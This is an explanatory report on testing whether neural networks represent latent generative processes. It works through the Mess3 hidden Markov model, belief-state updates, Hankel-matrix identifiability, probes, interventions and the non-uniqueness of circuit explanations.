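# Testing whether neural networks represent latent generative processes: evidence from outputs and evidence from weights

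## Latent processes, their operators, and where to look for them in a network

A neural network trained on sequences of tokens (words, letters, game moves or arbitrary symbols) learns to assign a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Part of the source that produces the sequences is usually hidden. A *latent generative process* is a source that passes through internal states, which affect which tokens appear but are not included in the training data. A network that predicts such data well may have learned to represent the process internally, or it may use a simpler method.

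In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) describe two intuitions that people have about language models. One is that the models are "stochastic parrots" that recombine surface patterns. The other is that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it, which they illustrate with a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. They consider this second intuition natural but not formal. The question is hard to settle with ordinary text because nobody can write down the process that generates it. Much of the research therefore starts with artificial data generated by a small process that the experimenters chose, so that they know exactly what they are looking for.

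### Hidden Markov models and their operators

The latent process is usually a *hidden Markov model* (HMM), which moves at random among hidden states and emits a visible token at each move. Each token x has a matrix T^(x), called a *transition operator*, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. Summing these matrices over all tokens gives T, whose entries are the probabilities of moving from state i to state j regardless of the token emitted.

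The running example here is Mess3, a family of HMMs with three hidden states (1, 2, 3) and three tokens (0, 1, 2). Two numbers, α and x, pick out a member of the family. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, trained small networks at several settings, among them α = 0.6 and x = 0.15. At that setting the process stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and goes to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits the token that belongs to the state it has just reached (0 for state 1, 1 for state 2, 2 for state 3) with probability 0.6, and each of the other tokens with probability 0.2. Staying in state 1 and emitting a 0 thus has probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, which is the top left entry of T^(0):

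```
            to 1    to 2    to 3
from 1      0.42    0.03    0.03
from 2      0.09    0.14    0.03
from 3      0.09    0.03    0.14
```

T^(1) and T^(2) follow the same pattern, with their large entries in the second and third columns, respectively. The row sums of T^(0) give the chance that the next token is 0, which is 0.48 from state 1 and 0.26 from either of the others. A single token is therefore rather weak evidence about the hidden state.

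An HMM also needs an initial distribution over its hidden states. The standard choice is the *stationary distribution*, which T leaves unchanged. Mess3 is symmetric in its three states, so its stationary distribution is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

### Tracking the hidden state

An observer who knows all three operators still does not know which hidden state the process is in. The best the observer can do is compute the *belief state*, the probability distribution over hidden states given the tokens seen so far. ("Belief" is a technical term here and does not imply a mind.) After each new token, the observer multiplies the current belief, written as a row, by that token's operator, then divides the result by the sum of its entries so that they add up to one.

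If the starting vector is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and the first token is 0, the first entry of the product is (0.42 + 0.09 + 0.09)/3 = 0.2, and the other two are each (0.03 + 0.14 + 0.03)/3, or about 0.067. The three entries add up to 1/3, and dividing each by that sum gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Repeating the multiplication and division for longer sequences gives the values below.

| Tokens so far | Belief over states 1, 2, 3 | Probability that the next token is 0, 1, 2 |
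|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| 0 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 0.392, 0.304, 0.304 |
| 0, 0 | 0.735, 0.133, 0.133 | 0.422, 0.289, 0.289 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.788, 0.106, 0.106 | 0.433, 0.283, 0.283 |
| 0, 1 | 0.316, 0.513, 0.171 | 0.329, 0.373, 0.298 |
| 1, 0 | 0.513, 0.316, 0.171 | 0.373, 0.329, 0.298 |

Each additional 0 raises the belief in state 1 by a smaller amount. The belief levels off at 9/11, about 0.818, because the process can always change state between observations. The belief also depends on the order of the symbols, so 0 then 1 leaves a different belief from 1 then 0.

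The last column averages the states' token probabilities, weighted by the belief. After one 0, the probability of another is 0.6 × 0.48 + 0.2 × 0.26 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.392. (If a second 0 appears, the update divides by this same sum.) In Mess3, the probability of a token is always 0.26 plus 0.22 times the belief in its corresponding state, and inverting this formula recovers the belief from the prediction. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, state more generally that beliefs and next-token probabilities in Mess3 are linearly equivalent.

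Many processes lack this property. Shai and colleagues give the example of one that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who arrives at an unknown point in the cycle and sees 0, 1 knows that a random bit comes next and that a 0 follows it. An observer who sees 1, 0 also gives even odds for the next token, but cannot tell which of two states the process is in and expects something quite different one step later. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) conclude more generally, in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, that a predictor that remembered only its next-token probabilities would merge histories like these two and predict worse at some later point. Good prediction over a whole sequence therefore requires the belief state or something equivalent.

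### The parts of a transformer

Most of the experiments use transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Piotrowski and colleagues trained a single-layer transformer, which is small enough to describe in full.

Each token, together with its position in the sequence, selects a learned vector of 64 numbers, its *embedding*. This vector is the initial value of the *residual stream*, the running vector at each position that later parts of the network read from and add to. An *attention head* then moves information between positions. For a position d and each position s up to and including d, it multiplies the residual vector at d by a query matrix W_Q and the one at s by a key matrix W_K, then takes the inner product of the results. A softmax turns these scores into attention weights by exponentiating them and scaling them to add up to one. Position d receives the weighted sum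 of the vectors W_O W_V x_s, where x_s is the residual vector at position s and W_V and W_O are two more learned matrices. W_Q and W_K form the *QK circuit*, which sets how strongly the head attends to each position, and W_V and W_O form the *OV circuit*, which sets what it copies from there.

After attention, a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a small network with a nonlinear step in the middle, processes each position separately. A final matrix and another softmax turn the residual vector into output probabilities. Larger transformers stack many such layers with many heads in each.

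None of this looks much like the belief update. The update is sequential, since the belief after three tokens depends on the belief after two, whereas an attention layer handles all positions at once and has to combine the past in a single weighted sum. The networks are also far larger than the processes they are trained on. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained transformers with about 142,000 parameters on a Mess3 process, which has only two parameters. We should not expect to find the entries of T^(0) written directly in one of the weight matrices of such a network.

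### Outputs, activations and weights

There are three places to look, and they call for different kinds of test.

The *outputs* are the predicted probabilities. An *output test* feeds in token sequences and compares the network's predictions with the correct probabilities. For example, after a single 0, a network trained on this Mess3 process should return something close to (0.392, 0.304, 0.304). With contexts of ten tokens there are only 3^10 = 59,049 full-length cases, so an experimenter can check every one. The usual summary is the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. Riechers and colleagues show that at each position this loss cannot fall below the remaining entropy of the process, its irreducible unpredictability, so the relevant measure is how far the loss exceeds that entropy.

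For Mess3 at this setting, the loss floor barely changes with context, from 1.099 for the first token to 1.091 for the second. A network that ignored the first token could still predict the second with a loss less than 0.008 above the floor. Average loss is therefore an insensitive test of whether a network follows the process, and comparing its predictions context by context is a better one.

*Activations* are the intermediate numbers a network computes between an input and its output, such as the residual stream vector at each position, and they change with the input. An *activation probe* is a simple model trained to predict some quantity from them. For Mess3, one computes the true belief for each context, fits a linear map (plus a constant) from the 64 residual stream numbers to the three belief entries on some of the contexts, and checks the fit on the rest. Shai and colleagues did this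 and found that the belief can be recovered from the activations.

Farrugia-Roberts tracked excess loss and probe error on the same 16 networks through 10 million training steps. The two fell together, each roughly as a power law. In one run of 100 million steps, however, the probe error later rose before it began to flatten out. So a network need not reach the exact Bayesian beliefs, however long it trains. Farrugia-Roberts claims only a correlation between the two measures.

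*Weights* are the entries of the network's matrices, which stay the same for every input once training stops. A *weight test* needs a prediction of what those matrices must look like if they carry out the update, and for Mess3 we can derive one. Each hidden move multiplies the difference between a belief and the uniform distribution by 1 − 3x = 0.55, so evidence from a token should fade at that rate. The QK circuit should then produce attention that is multiplied by about 0.55 for each step back, whatever the tokens are. The OV circuit should turn the three token embeddings into vectors pointing towards the three corners of a triangle, one corner per hidden state. Piotrowski and colleagues found a pattern close to this in their trained network.

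### Three claims in one phrase

"The network represents the process" can mean that the network's predictions match the process, that its activations encode the process's state, or that its weights carry out the process's update. Evidence for one of these claims may not settle the others.

A predictor can closely match the correct probabilities without tracking a hidden state. For example, a nine-row table could list the best prediction for each possible pair of last tokens. After 0, 0, it always gives another 0 a probability of 0.422, but the correct probability is 0.433 if the token before that pair was also a 0 and 0.413 if it was a 1. The table is wrong by about one percentage point, and a table that used more preceding tokens would be closer, but neither would contain a belief or an operator. Balcells and colleagues give the same caution about their accuracy measurements on large language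 models, since a heuristic over a short run of recent tokens could reach the accuracy they observed.

Showing that a network encodes a state does not establish that it computes the update either. Shai and colleagues showed that belief states are present in their networks, but say they did not test whether the networks contain a circuit for Bayesian updating. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, distinguishes encoding from updating, since a network's state can contain the right variable while the network advances that variable incorrectly. A failed probe can also be misleading. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts another small HMM perfectly, although its activations do not represent the belief geometry linearly and a linear probe would therefore find little.

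The claim about the update is the hardest to establish, because it concerns how the network arrives at its answers. Different sets of operators can also generate exactly the same data, so the update is defined only up to the choice among those sets.

### A definition of a learned world model

Papers on this subject often say "world model" where this report says "representation of the process". The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that the field still has no universally accepted definition of the term and uses it for planning systems, video generators and the internals of language models. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) offer a definition that experimenters can test. It concerns the inside of the network, so perfect accuracy is not enough to meet it. They argue that a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly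 from a lookup table of move sequences, and that calling this a model of the game would not be useful.

The definition starts from a world W, which produces inputs X through some observation process. The network computes outputs Y from X through an internal layer Z. Z contains a world model M if one simple function, g, computes M from Z and another simple function computes M directly from W. "Simple" means belonging to a class of functions that the experimenter fixes in advance. For g, this is often the class of linear functions, which makes the test a linear probe. Without this restriction the definition would be trivial, since a complicated enough g could extract almost anything. In Mess3, W is the history of states and tokens, and Z might be the residual stream after the last layer. The tokens never fully reveal the hidden state, so M cannot be that state, and the natural candidate is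 the belief.

Even with simple functions, trivial cases slip through, and Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude them.

A world model is *learned* only if no comparably simple function reads M directly from the input. Otherwise the information was already accessible in the data, and finding it in the network doesn't show that the network computed it. Simple word co-occurrence counts, for example, already contain a rough linear picture of facts such as which capital belongs to which country. In Mess3, a linear function of the input comes close to the exact beliefs. This function, which Piotrowski and colleagues use in their analysis, starts from the uniform distribution and adds a separate, fading correction for every past token. For state 1 it gives 0.747 after two 0s and 0.827 after three, where the exact beliefs are 0.735 and 0.788. A good probe score is therefore weak evidence of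 learning until it is compared with the score of the same kind of probe on the raw tokens, or on a random transformation of them, a control that Li and colleagues also suggest.

It is *emergent* only if no simple function reads M from the output. For example, sentiment is not emergent in a network trained to report the sentiment of a review, because the output already gives it. Mess3 also fails this test, at least if the output is taken to be the predicted probabilities, because subtracting 0.26 from a token's probability and dividing by 0.22 gives the belief. Any network that predicts Mess3 well will therefore pass a linear belief probe somewhere near its output. For this reason, Balcells and colleagues use Mess3 as a contrast to processes whose beliefs contain more information than the next-token probabilities.

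It is *causal* if the later part of the network uses it. A large layer has room for information that nothing downstream uses, and a probe will still find that information. An *intervention* tests for use by changing the activations so that the belief is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) instead of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and checking whether the probability of 0.392 moves from token 0 to token 1. If M fully determines the output, Li and colleagues call the model causally complete. They expect this only for artificial tasks, and speculate that general-purpose systems will have at most a *local* world model, which holds for some range of inputs. They also allow the equations to hold approximately, so a network may combine a world model with heuristics, and the world model then explains only part of the network's behaviour.

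The definition suits activation probes, and Li and colleagues describe it as largely a reframing of ideas from the probing literature. They deliberately leave out the update, so a network only has to represent the current state, and they leave the effects of actions to later work. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do neural networks learn world models?*, also define success as recovering the latent variables behind the data. They prove that, under mild assumptions, networks trained on many tasks with a bias towards low-degree functions recover these variables, although the result is sensitive to the architecture.

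*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) defines a latent world model more strictly, as a learned system for updating a state, and excludes representations that encode a situation without modelling how it changes. A Mess3 network whose activations only held the right belief at each position could meet the 2025 definition, if it passed the added conditions, without meeting this one.

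## What outputs and weights can determine in principle

An experimenter with unlimited time could record the probability that a network gives to every possible next token after every possible context. That record would settle some questions about the latent process but leave open most questions about how the network arrives at its predictions. A complete copy of the weights removes only some of this uncertainty.

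The record of a model's outputs has to include the probabilities, because two models can agree on the most likely token at every position and still have very different distributions, as the post *how far can observation take us* points out. For example, after a single 0 in Mess3, a model that gave another 0 a probability of 0.9 would have the same most likely token as one that gave it the correct 0.392.

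### Different operators, identical predictions

Multiplying a network's successive next-token probabilities gives the probability of a whole sequence. For an HMM with starting distribution π, written as a row, this is

```
P(x1, x2, ..., xn) = π T^(x1) T^(x2) ... T^(xn) 1
```

where the final 1 is a column of ones, which adds up the entries. In Mess3 the sequence 0, 0 has probability 1/3 × 0.392, or about 0.131. Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2008), in *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models*, build their method on this formula, which they trace back to automata theory in the 1960s.

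The formula does not determine the operators uniquely. For any invertible matrix S, replacing π with πS, each T^(x) with S^-1 T^(x) S, and the final column with S^-1 1 leaves the probability of every sequence unchanged, because each S in the product is next to an S^-1 and cancels. The new operators describe the same belief in different coordinates.

For example, we could describe a Mess3 belief by its total, its first entry and its second entry, instead of by its three entries. The starting vector becomes (1, 1/3, 1/3), the end vector simply picks out the first coordinate, and T^(0) becomes

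```
0.26    0.09    0.03
0.22    0.33    0
0       0       0.11
```

Multiplying the starting vector by this matrix gives (0.333, 0.2, 0.067). The first number is the probability of a 0, and dividing the other two by it gives the familiar beliefs of 0.6 and 0.2. In these coordinates the operator for token 2 has two entries of −0.22, so its entries can't all be probabilities. *Links Between Multiplicity Automata, Observable Operator Models and Predictive State Representations* (Thon and Jaeger, 2015) covers *observable operator models*, a generalization of HMMs that allows negative entries.

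One might hope to exclude these alternatives by insisting on genuine probabilities. That isn't enough. Let S move every belief one tenth of the way towards the uniform distribution. All the operator entries stay positive, and T^(0) becomes

```
0.417    0.040    0.040
0.078    0.142    0.032
0.078    0.032    0.142
```

This is a valid HMM with three states and different transition operators. After one 0, an observer using it would hold the belief (0.573, 0.213, 0.213) instead of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), but every later prediction would be exactly the same as under the original HMM.

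Assuming that each token depends only on the state the process has just reached rules out this rival. Mess3 satisfies this assumption, but when the rival ends up in state 1, it emits a 0 with probability 0.595 if it was already there and 0.523 if it came from another state. Hsu and colleagues make this assumption and describe an additional step, due to Mossel and Roch, that then recovers the original transition and emission probabilities, though they believe the step is generally unstable. Output data cannot justify the assumption, because the rival produces the same data.

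### The Hankel matrix

So far this only shows that a change of basis is invisible in the outputs. To see that nothing else about the smallest set of operators is invisible, arrange the sequence probabilities in a *Hankel matrix*. It has a row for every possible prefix u and a column for every possible suffix v, and the entry is the probability of u followed by v. The matrix is infinite, but its top left corner for Mess3 looks like this:

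| Prefix | Suffix: none | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.131 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.101 | 0.131 | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.131 |

The first column of numbers is the sum of the other three, so this corner has rank 3 (only three of its columns are independent). Adding longer prefixes and suffixes never raises the rank, because each entry is the dot product of three numbers that depend on the prefix u, πT^(u), and three numbers that depend on the suffix v, T^(v)1. Here T^(u) is the product of the operators for the tokens in u.

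*Efficient Planning under Partial Observability with Unnormalized Q Functions and Spectral Learning* (2019) states the general theorem that the rank of the Hankel matrix equals the size of the smallest *weighted automaton* that computes the same function. A weighted automaton consists of a start vector, an end vector and one matrix per token, and their entries need not be probabilities. The outputs therefore determine how many dimensions a linear state must have.

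A process's output probabilities do not determine its number of hidden states. If state 1 of Mess3 were split into two copies that behaved identically, the process would have four hidden states but the same Hankel matrix, of rank 3.

*Spectral learning* uses the theorem to compute the operators. It starts with a finite block H of the Hankel matrix that has the same rank as the whole matrix. For each token x, it also uses a second block H_x, which contains the probabilities of the sequences uxv. The singular value decomposition factors H into a tall matrix F times a wide matrix B, where the number of columns in F equals the rank. In the corresponding coordinates, H_x = F T^(x) B, so multiplying H_x by the pseudo-inverse of F on the left and that of B on the right gives the operator T^(x).

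The version by Hsu and colleagues needs only the probabilities of single tokens, pairs and triples. For Mess3, the exact probabilities of the 27 three-token sequences are therefore enough to compute the probability of a sequence of any length.

This works only if every hidden state has a positive starting probability and the transition and emission matrices both have rank equal to the number of states. The rank condition excludes a state whose token distribution is a mixture of the others'. It also excludes the repeating cycle of 0, 1 and a random bit, which has three states but only two tokens. Hsu and colleagues note that looking at several tokens at a time can relax the requirement on the emission matrix. But some bound on the complexity of the process is still necessary, because a source could follow Mess3 for a thousand tokens and then switch to another rule, and shorter sequences would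 not reveal the switch.

Operators of the smallest possible size that give a particular Hankel matrix H are unique up to a change of basis. To prove this, suppose two such sets of operators give H = FB = F'B'. Since all four factors have full rank, F' = FS and B' = S^-1 B for some invertible S. Each block H_x then equals both F T^(x) B and FS T'^(x) S^-1 B. Cancelling F on the left and B on the right gives T'^(x) = S^-1 T^(x) S.

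Only quantities that stay the same under a change of basis, such as eigenvalues, are therefore facts about the data. The others depend on how the process is described. The three versions of T^(0) above have different entries but the same eigenvalues, 0.44, 0.15 and 0.11. The largest, 0.44, is also the probability of another 0 after a long run of 0s. The summed operator T has the eigenvalues 1, 0.55 and 0.55, and 0.55 is the fading rate derived earlier. The eigenvalue 0.55 is a well-defined target for a weight test, but the entry 0.42 is not, unless some further assumption selects the basis.

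The same reasoning applies to belief states. Hsu and colleagues compute an internal state from observable quantities alone and prove that it is an invertible linear transformation of the belief. So if we can recover (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) from a network's activations with a linear probe, we can recover (0.573, 0.213, 0.213) just as well. We therefore can't use the probe to determine which of the two HMMs the network "really" uses, and the question is probably meaningless if both give the same predictions through the same computation.

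### Machines that the outputs cannot tell apart

Operators describe the data. Nothing in the derivation requires the network that made the predictions to contain them, in any basis. Consider three ways of predicting Mess3 perfectly for contexts of up to ten tokens:

- A lookup table has one row for each context, 88,573 rows in all, with the correct probabilities written in each.
- A recurrent network holds three numbers and multiplies them by T^(x) whenever token x arrives.
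- A feed-forward network contains ten copies of that multiplication in successive layers, and each layer runs once.

An output test limited to ten tokens cannot distinguish these machines, however many contexts it covers. At eleven tokens, the lookup table has no matching row and the feed-forward network has too few layers, but a bigger table or an extra layer makes the outputs match again. Longer tests can therefore rule out particular tables and networks, but not lookup tables or feed-forward networks in general.

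Size is a better argument against the table. A table covering sequences of up to twenty tokens would need more than five billion rows, far more than the number of parameters in any of the small transformers trained on Mess3. These networks therefore can't store a literal table, though they could store a compressed approximation of one. The argument also requires knowing a network's parameter count, which its outputs don't provide.

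Confusing a lookup table with an algorithm is also a practical problem. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on interpreting neural networks, gives an example with a *transcoder*, a replacement component trained to imitate part of a model. The original model computes the absolute value of its input. When one data point is repeated in training, the transcoder develops a feature that responds to that point and outputs the memorized answer. The answer is correct, but the original model computes it the same way it does for any other input.

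### When no number of trials is enough

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out when an experiment can settle a claim about a network's internals, and at what cost. Let θ be the network's actual mechanism and let the claim be true of it. Other possible mechanisms θ' would make the claim false. The experimenter has a set of possible actions a, each of which prepares the system in some way and records some of its variables, and spends a fraction w_a of the trials on each. The *information distance* is

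```
D*(θ) = max over w, min over θ', of  Σ_a  w_a KL(P_θ^a || P_θ'^a)
```

Here P_θ^a is the distribution of results that action a gives under mechanism θ, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio per trial in favour of θ over θ'. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, since θ' may approach the closest value without reaching it.) D* is the average evidence per trial against the most similar mechanism that would falsify the claim, if we divide the trials among the actions as well as possible.

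A *certificate* at level α is a rule for asserting the claim that errs with probability at most α, whatever the mechanism and however long the experiment runs. He et al. prove that if D* = 0, every certificate asserts the true claim with probability at most α, at every sample size. In the simplest case, some falsifying θ' gives exactly the same data as θ, so the rule must assert the claim equally often under both. Because the claim is false under θ', that probability can be at most α. A limiting argument covers falsifying mechanisms whose data come arbitrarily close to matching.

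If D* is positive, a certificate that is sure to assert the claim needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. An adaptive procedure attains this bound in the limit as α goes to zero.

The formula also bounds the number of samples an ordinary output test needs. After three 0s, the nine-row table described earlier gives another 0 a probability of 0.422 instead of the correct 0.433. Suppose an experimenter could only sample tokens from a correct network in that context, and wanted to certify at the 5% level that its probability of a 0 was above the table's. D* would be about 0.00029, and the bound would be roughly 10,500 samples. If the experimenter could read the network's probabilities directly, one reading would be enough.

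He and colleagues construct a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain for which D* is exactly 0. The recurrent network has four binary units. At each step, every unit computes the parity of the other three (whether an odd number of them are on) and is correct with probabilities between 0.78 and 0.85. In the chain, the first unit is a fair coin and each later unit copies the one before it with reliability 0.697. The experimenter sets unit 1 and reads the output two steps later, from unit 1 of the recurrent network or unit 3 of the chain.

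If each unit is written as +1 or −1, a parity is a product of signs. Over two steps in the recurrent network, the starting sign of unit 1 appears three times in the output's product and every other starting sign appears twice, so the others cancel and the output is the input multiplied by noise with an average of 0.155. In the chain, each of two copying steps multiplies the signal by 0.394 on average, and 0.394 squared is also 0.155. In both systems, the output therefore equals the input with probability 0.578, whatever the starting state of the other units.

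The recurrent network and the chain differ internally in *integrated information*, which measures how much a system's influence on its own past and next states depends on the connections between its parts. The recurrent network has 0.28 bits and the chain has exactly zero. The measure comes from a contested theory of consciousness, and He and colleagues use it as a stress test for their theory of measurement. Input–output trials at this delay cannot certify that the recurrent network's value is above zero, however many are run. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds in about four trials.

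The outputs match only at a delay of two steps, not at one or three. But He and colleagues also prove that any recurrent network of this kind with n units has a feed-forward counterpart with n(T + 1) units that matches it over a chosen horizon of T steps. The construction copies the units for each step, much like the ten-layer Mess3 network above.

Recording only some of a network's internal units can also leave its mechanism undetermined. If one unit of the four-unit parity network is not recorded, mechanisms whose integrated information differs by up to 1.13 bits can produce identical one-step recordings. With several hidden units in a parity network, even long recordings depend only on the product of the hidden units' reliabilities, suitably rescaled. Manually setting one hidden unit distinguishes mechanisms for which this product is the same.

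### Same accuracy, different circuits

These pairs were constructed, and training might in principle always find the same mechanism. He and colleagues tested this on 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, trained to report the running parity of six-bit sequences. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

To locate the parity inside a network, the experimenters used an *interchange intervention*. The network read a three-bit prefix and, separately, a different "donor" prefix. They replaced the activations of some hidden units with the donor's values, left the rest alone, and let the network read three more bits. If the output was the parity that follows from the donor prefix, the chosen units carried the information. They tried every set of units on all 512 combinations of bits and defined the circuit size as the number of units in the smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the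 time. The circuit size was 2 in ten networks, 3 in nineteen and 4 in one.

They then compared six language models with the GPT-2-small architecture: OpenAI's original and five others trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that occurs once. The models score between 98.9% and 99.8%. At the 90% threshold, OpenAI's model needs three attention heads to carry the answer and each of the other five needs two. At 95%, three of the five still need two heads and the other two need three.

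These differences show that accuracy does not determine how many components carry a variable. But the count depends on a cutoff, and two of the five seed models barely cleared the lower one, at 90.5% and 90.7%. In another run, a model's circuit size went from two to three and back late in training while its accuracy barely changed. Two networks could also store parity in different numbers of units but update it in the same way. The experiment is therefore good evidence that networks with equal outputs can have different internal arrangements, but weaker evidence that they follow different algorithms.

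### What the weights fix, and what they leave free

The weights and architecture together completely determine the function the network computes. Anyone who has both can run the network on any input the architecture accepts, including contexts longer than any in training, and can perform every intervention described above. They can also easily distinguish the pairs that no output test could separate, because a table, a loop and a stack of ten layers have different structures.

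The converse fails, since many sets of weights give the same function. Some of this freedom is just relabelling, and we can read it off the equations for a transformer:

- **Neuron order.** An MLP adds up the contributions of its hidden neurons, so the neurons can trade places if their incoming and outgoing weights move with them. Ten neurons have 3,628,800 orderings.
- **Neuron scale.** If the nonlinear step is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes nothing.
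- **Bases inside a head.** Attention scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_Q^T W_K. Multiplying W_Q by an invertible matrix A, and W_K by the inverse of A's transpose, leaves every score the same. The output likewise depends on W_V and W_O only through W_O W_V.
- **The basis of the residual stream.** We can rotate every vector in the stream, provided we rotate the matrices that write to it and apply the opposite rotation to those that read from it. Without normalization steps between layers, any invertible transformation would do.

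A weight test therefore should not depend on the order of the neurons or on the individual entries of W_Q. This is one reason to analyse the QK and OV circuits, which are products of the query and key matrices and of the output and value matrices, instead of the four matrices separately. Attention heads within a layer can also be reordered without changing the function the network computes, so differences in head numbers between the GPT-2 seeds mean little. The layers are much more consistent, as all five seed models pair a head from layer 8 with one from layer 9 or 10.

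A network that tracks its state linearly can use any basis, and the change of basis is the same invertible matrix S that appeared in the sequence probabilities. Such a network could implement the Mess3 update with S^-1 T^(0) S for any S, so a test would have to look for the eigenvalues 0.44, 0.15 and 0.11, which are the same for every S. If the network also rescaled its state at each step, the test could rely only on the ratios of these eigenvalues.

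Relabelled networks do the same calculation step by step, so these symmetries make a weight test harder but don't invalidate it. Weights can also differ in ways that relabelling can't explain, as when networks learn modular addition by different algorithms. One would find such a difference by examining the weights.

### Several explanations for one set of weights

Even with the weights fixed, more than one explanation of what they do may be acceptable. Méloux and colleagues raised this problem in 2025, using the statistical idea of *identifiability*. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets agreed criteria for validity. They considered two common strategies. In the first, a researcher finds a *circuit*, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour, and then interprets it. In the second, the researcher proposes an algorithm and then looks for a place in the network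 where interventions correspond to the algorithm's steps.

Researchers used toy networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation instead of searching for a good one. According to the summary in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), several structurally distinct circuits, several interpretations and several alignments all satisfied the current criteria at once.

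A network with two hidden neurons shows how this happens. It takes two bits, x and y. Neuron a computes x + y, neuron b computes max(0, x + y − 1), and the output is a − 2b, which counts as 1 if it is above one half. The network computes exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1.

One explanation is arithmetical: a counts the ones, b is the carry, and the output is the count minus twice the carry. Another is logical: a represents "x or y", b represents "x and y", and the output is "a but not b". If we replace either neuron's value with its value on any other input, both explanations correctly predict the resulting output bit. Their predictions differ only for the output before rounding. With a taken from the input (1, 1) and b from (1, 0), the output is 2, as the arithmetical explanation implies. The logical explanation implies a 1, because it treats a as the same for both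 inputs. Which explanations the experiment rules out therefore depends on how finely we measure the output, as well as on the weights.

The problem becomes much worse if the map between network and algorithm can be arbitrarily complex. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, an unrestricted map can match any neural network to any algorithm. Passing the intervention tests is then no evidence that the network implements a particular algorithm. As with probes, the usual remedy is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues argue that without this restriction, researchers have no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

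*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports later experiments on when multiple circuits appear in small networks trained on Boolean tasks. Larger hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits, while methods that encourage sparse weights were only weakly correlated with uniqueness. This suggests that sparsity alone may not single out the right explanation.

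*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested pretrained language models on questions that take two steps to answer. In one, the model must work out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba before it can reach the answer, Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about the main character. This usually changed the model's preferred answer from Scar to Simba, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did. He then tried all 4,096 subsets of the selected neurons. Among the questions where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. He identified these pairs from the models' scores and did not check them by generating answers.

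In the most useful reply to Méloux and colleagues, Makou and colleagues question whether different circuits mean different mechanisms. They tested five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task in which the input contains a sequence such as A B C D and later A B C, and the model should predict D. An automated method removed connections that had little effect on the task and kept the rest as the circuit. They ran it three times on each model for each of four token-frequency bands and a mixed control, which gave 75 circuits.

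The researchers conclude that the models use the same computation for rare and common tokens, and that the pruning method picks somewhat arbitrarily among redundant routes for it. The circuits for different frequency bands had different connections, but connections found in one band also helped in the others. In all models above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. The researchers could also swap internal representations between bands.

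To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt under one cue and to answer from memory under another. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the pipeline used on the Pythia models correctly found that the circuits differed in function. This makes the negative result for the Pythia models more convincing, but that result does not extend to token positions or to features inside a component, which they did not test.

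So a long list of valid circuits may overstate the number of different explanations. But the arithmetical and logical accounts of the exclusive-or network do differ, and we could not choose between them however much the circuits agreed. Knowing the latent process can narrow the choice, because the experimenter can derive a prediction, such as the 0.55 fading rate, before looking at the weights.

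## Testing the predictions of a fixed network

Many output tests use the trained network without changing it. The simplest check the average quality of its predictions or whether the predicted token is possible. More demanding tests check which whole sequences could follow.

### Loss against the best possible predictor

In a context where the correct next-token distribution is p and the network's is q, the expected loss splits into two parts:

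```
−Σ_x p(x) log q(x)  =  H(p) + KL(p || q)
```

H(p) is the entropy floor described earlier, and the KL divergence is the network's excess loss. The excess is zero only when q equals p. A network whose average loss equaled the floor would therefore predict the correct probabilities in every context the process can produce.

In practice the excess is never zero, and a small excess can hide a real difference. The nine-row table for Mess3, for example, has an excess of only about 0.0003 after 0, 0, 0. Averaging also hides errors in rare contexts. An excess of 1 in a context that occurs once in 10,000 predictions adds 0.0001 to the average.

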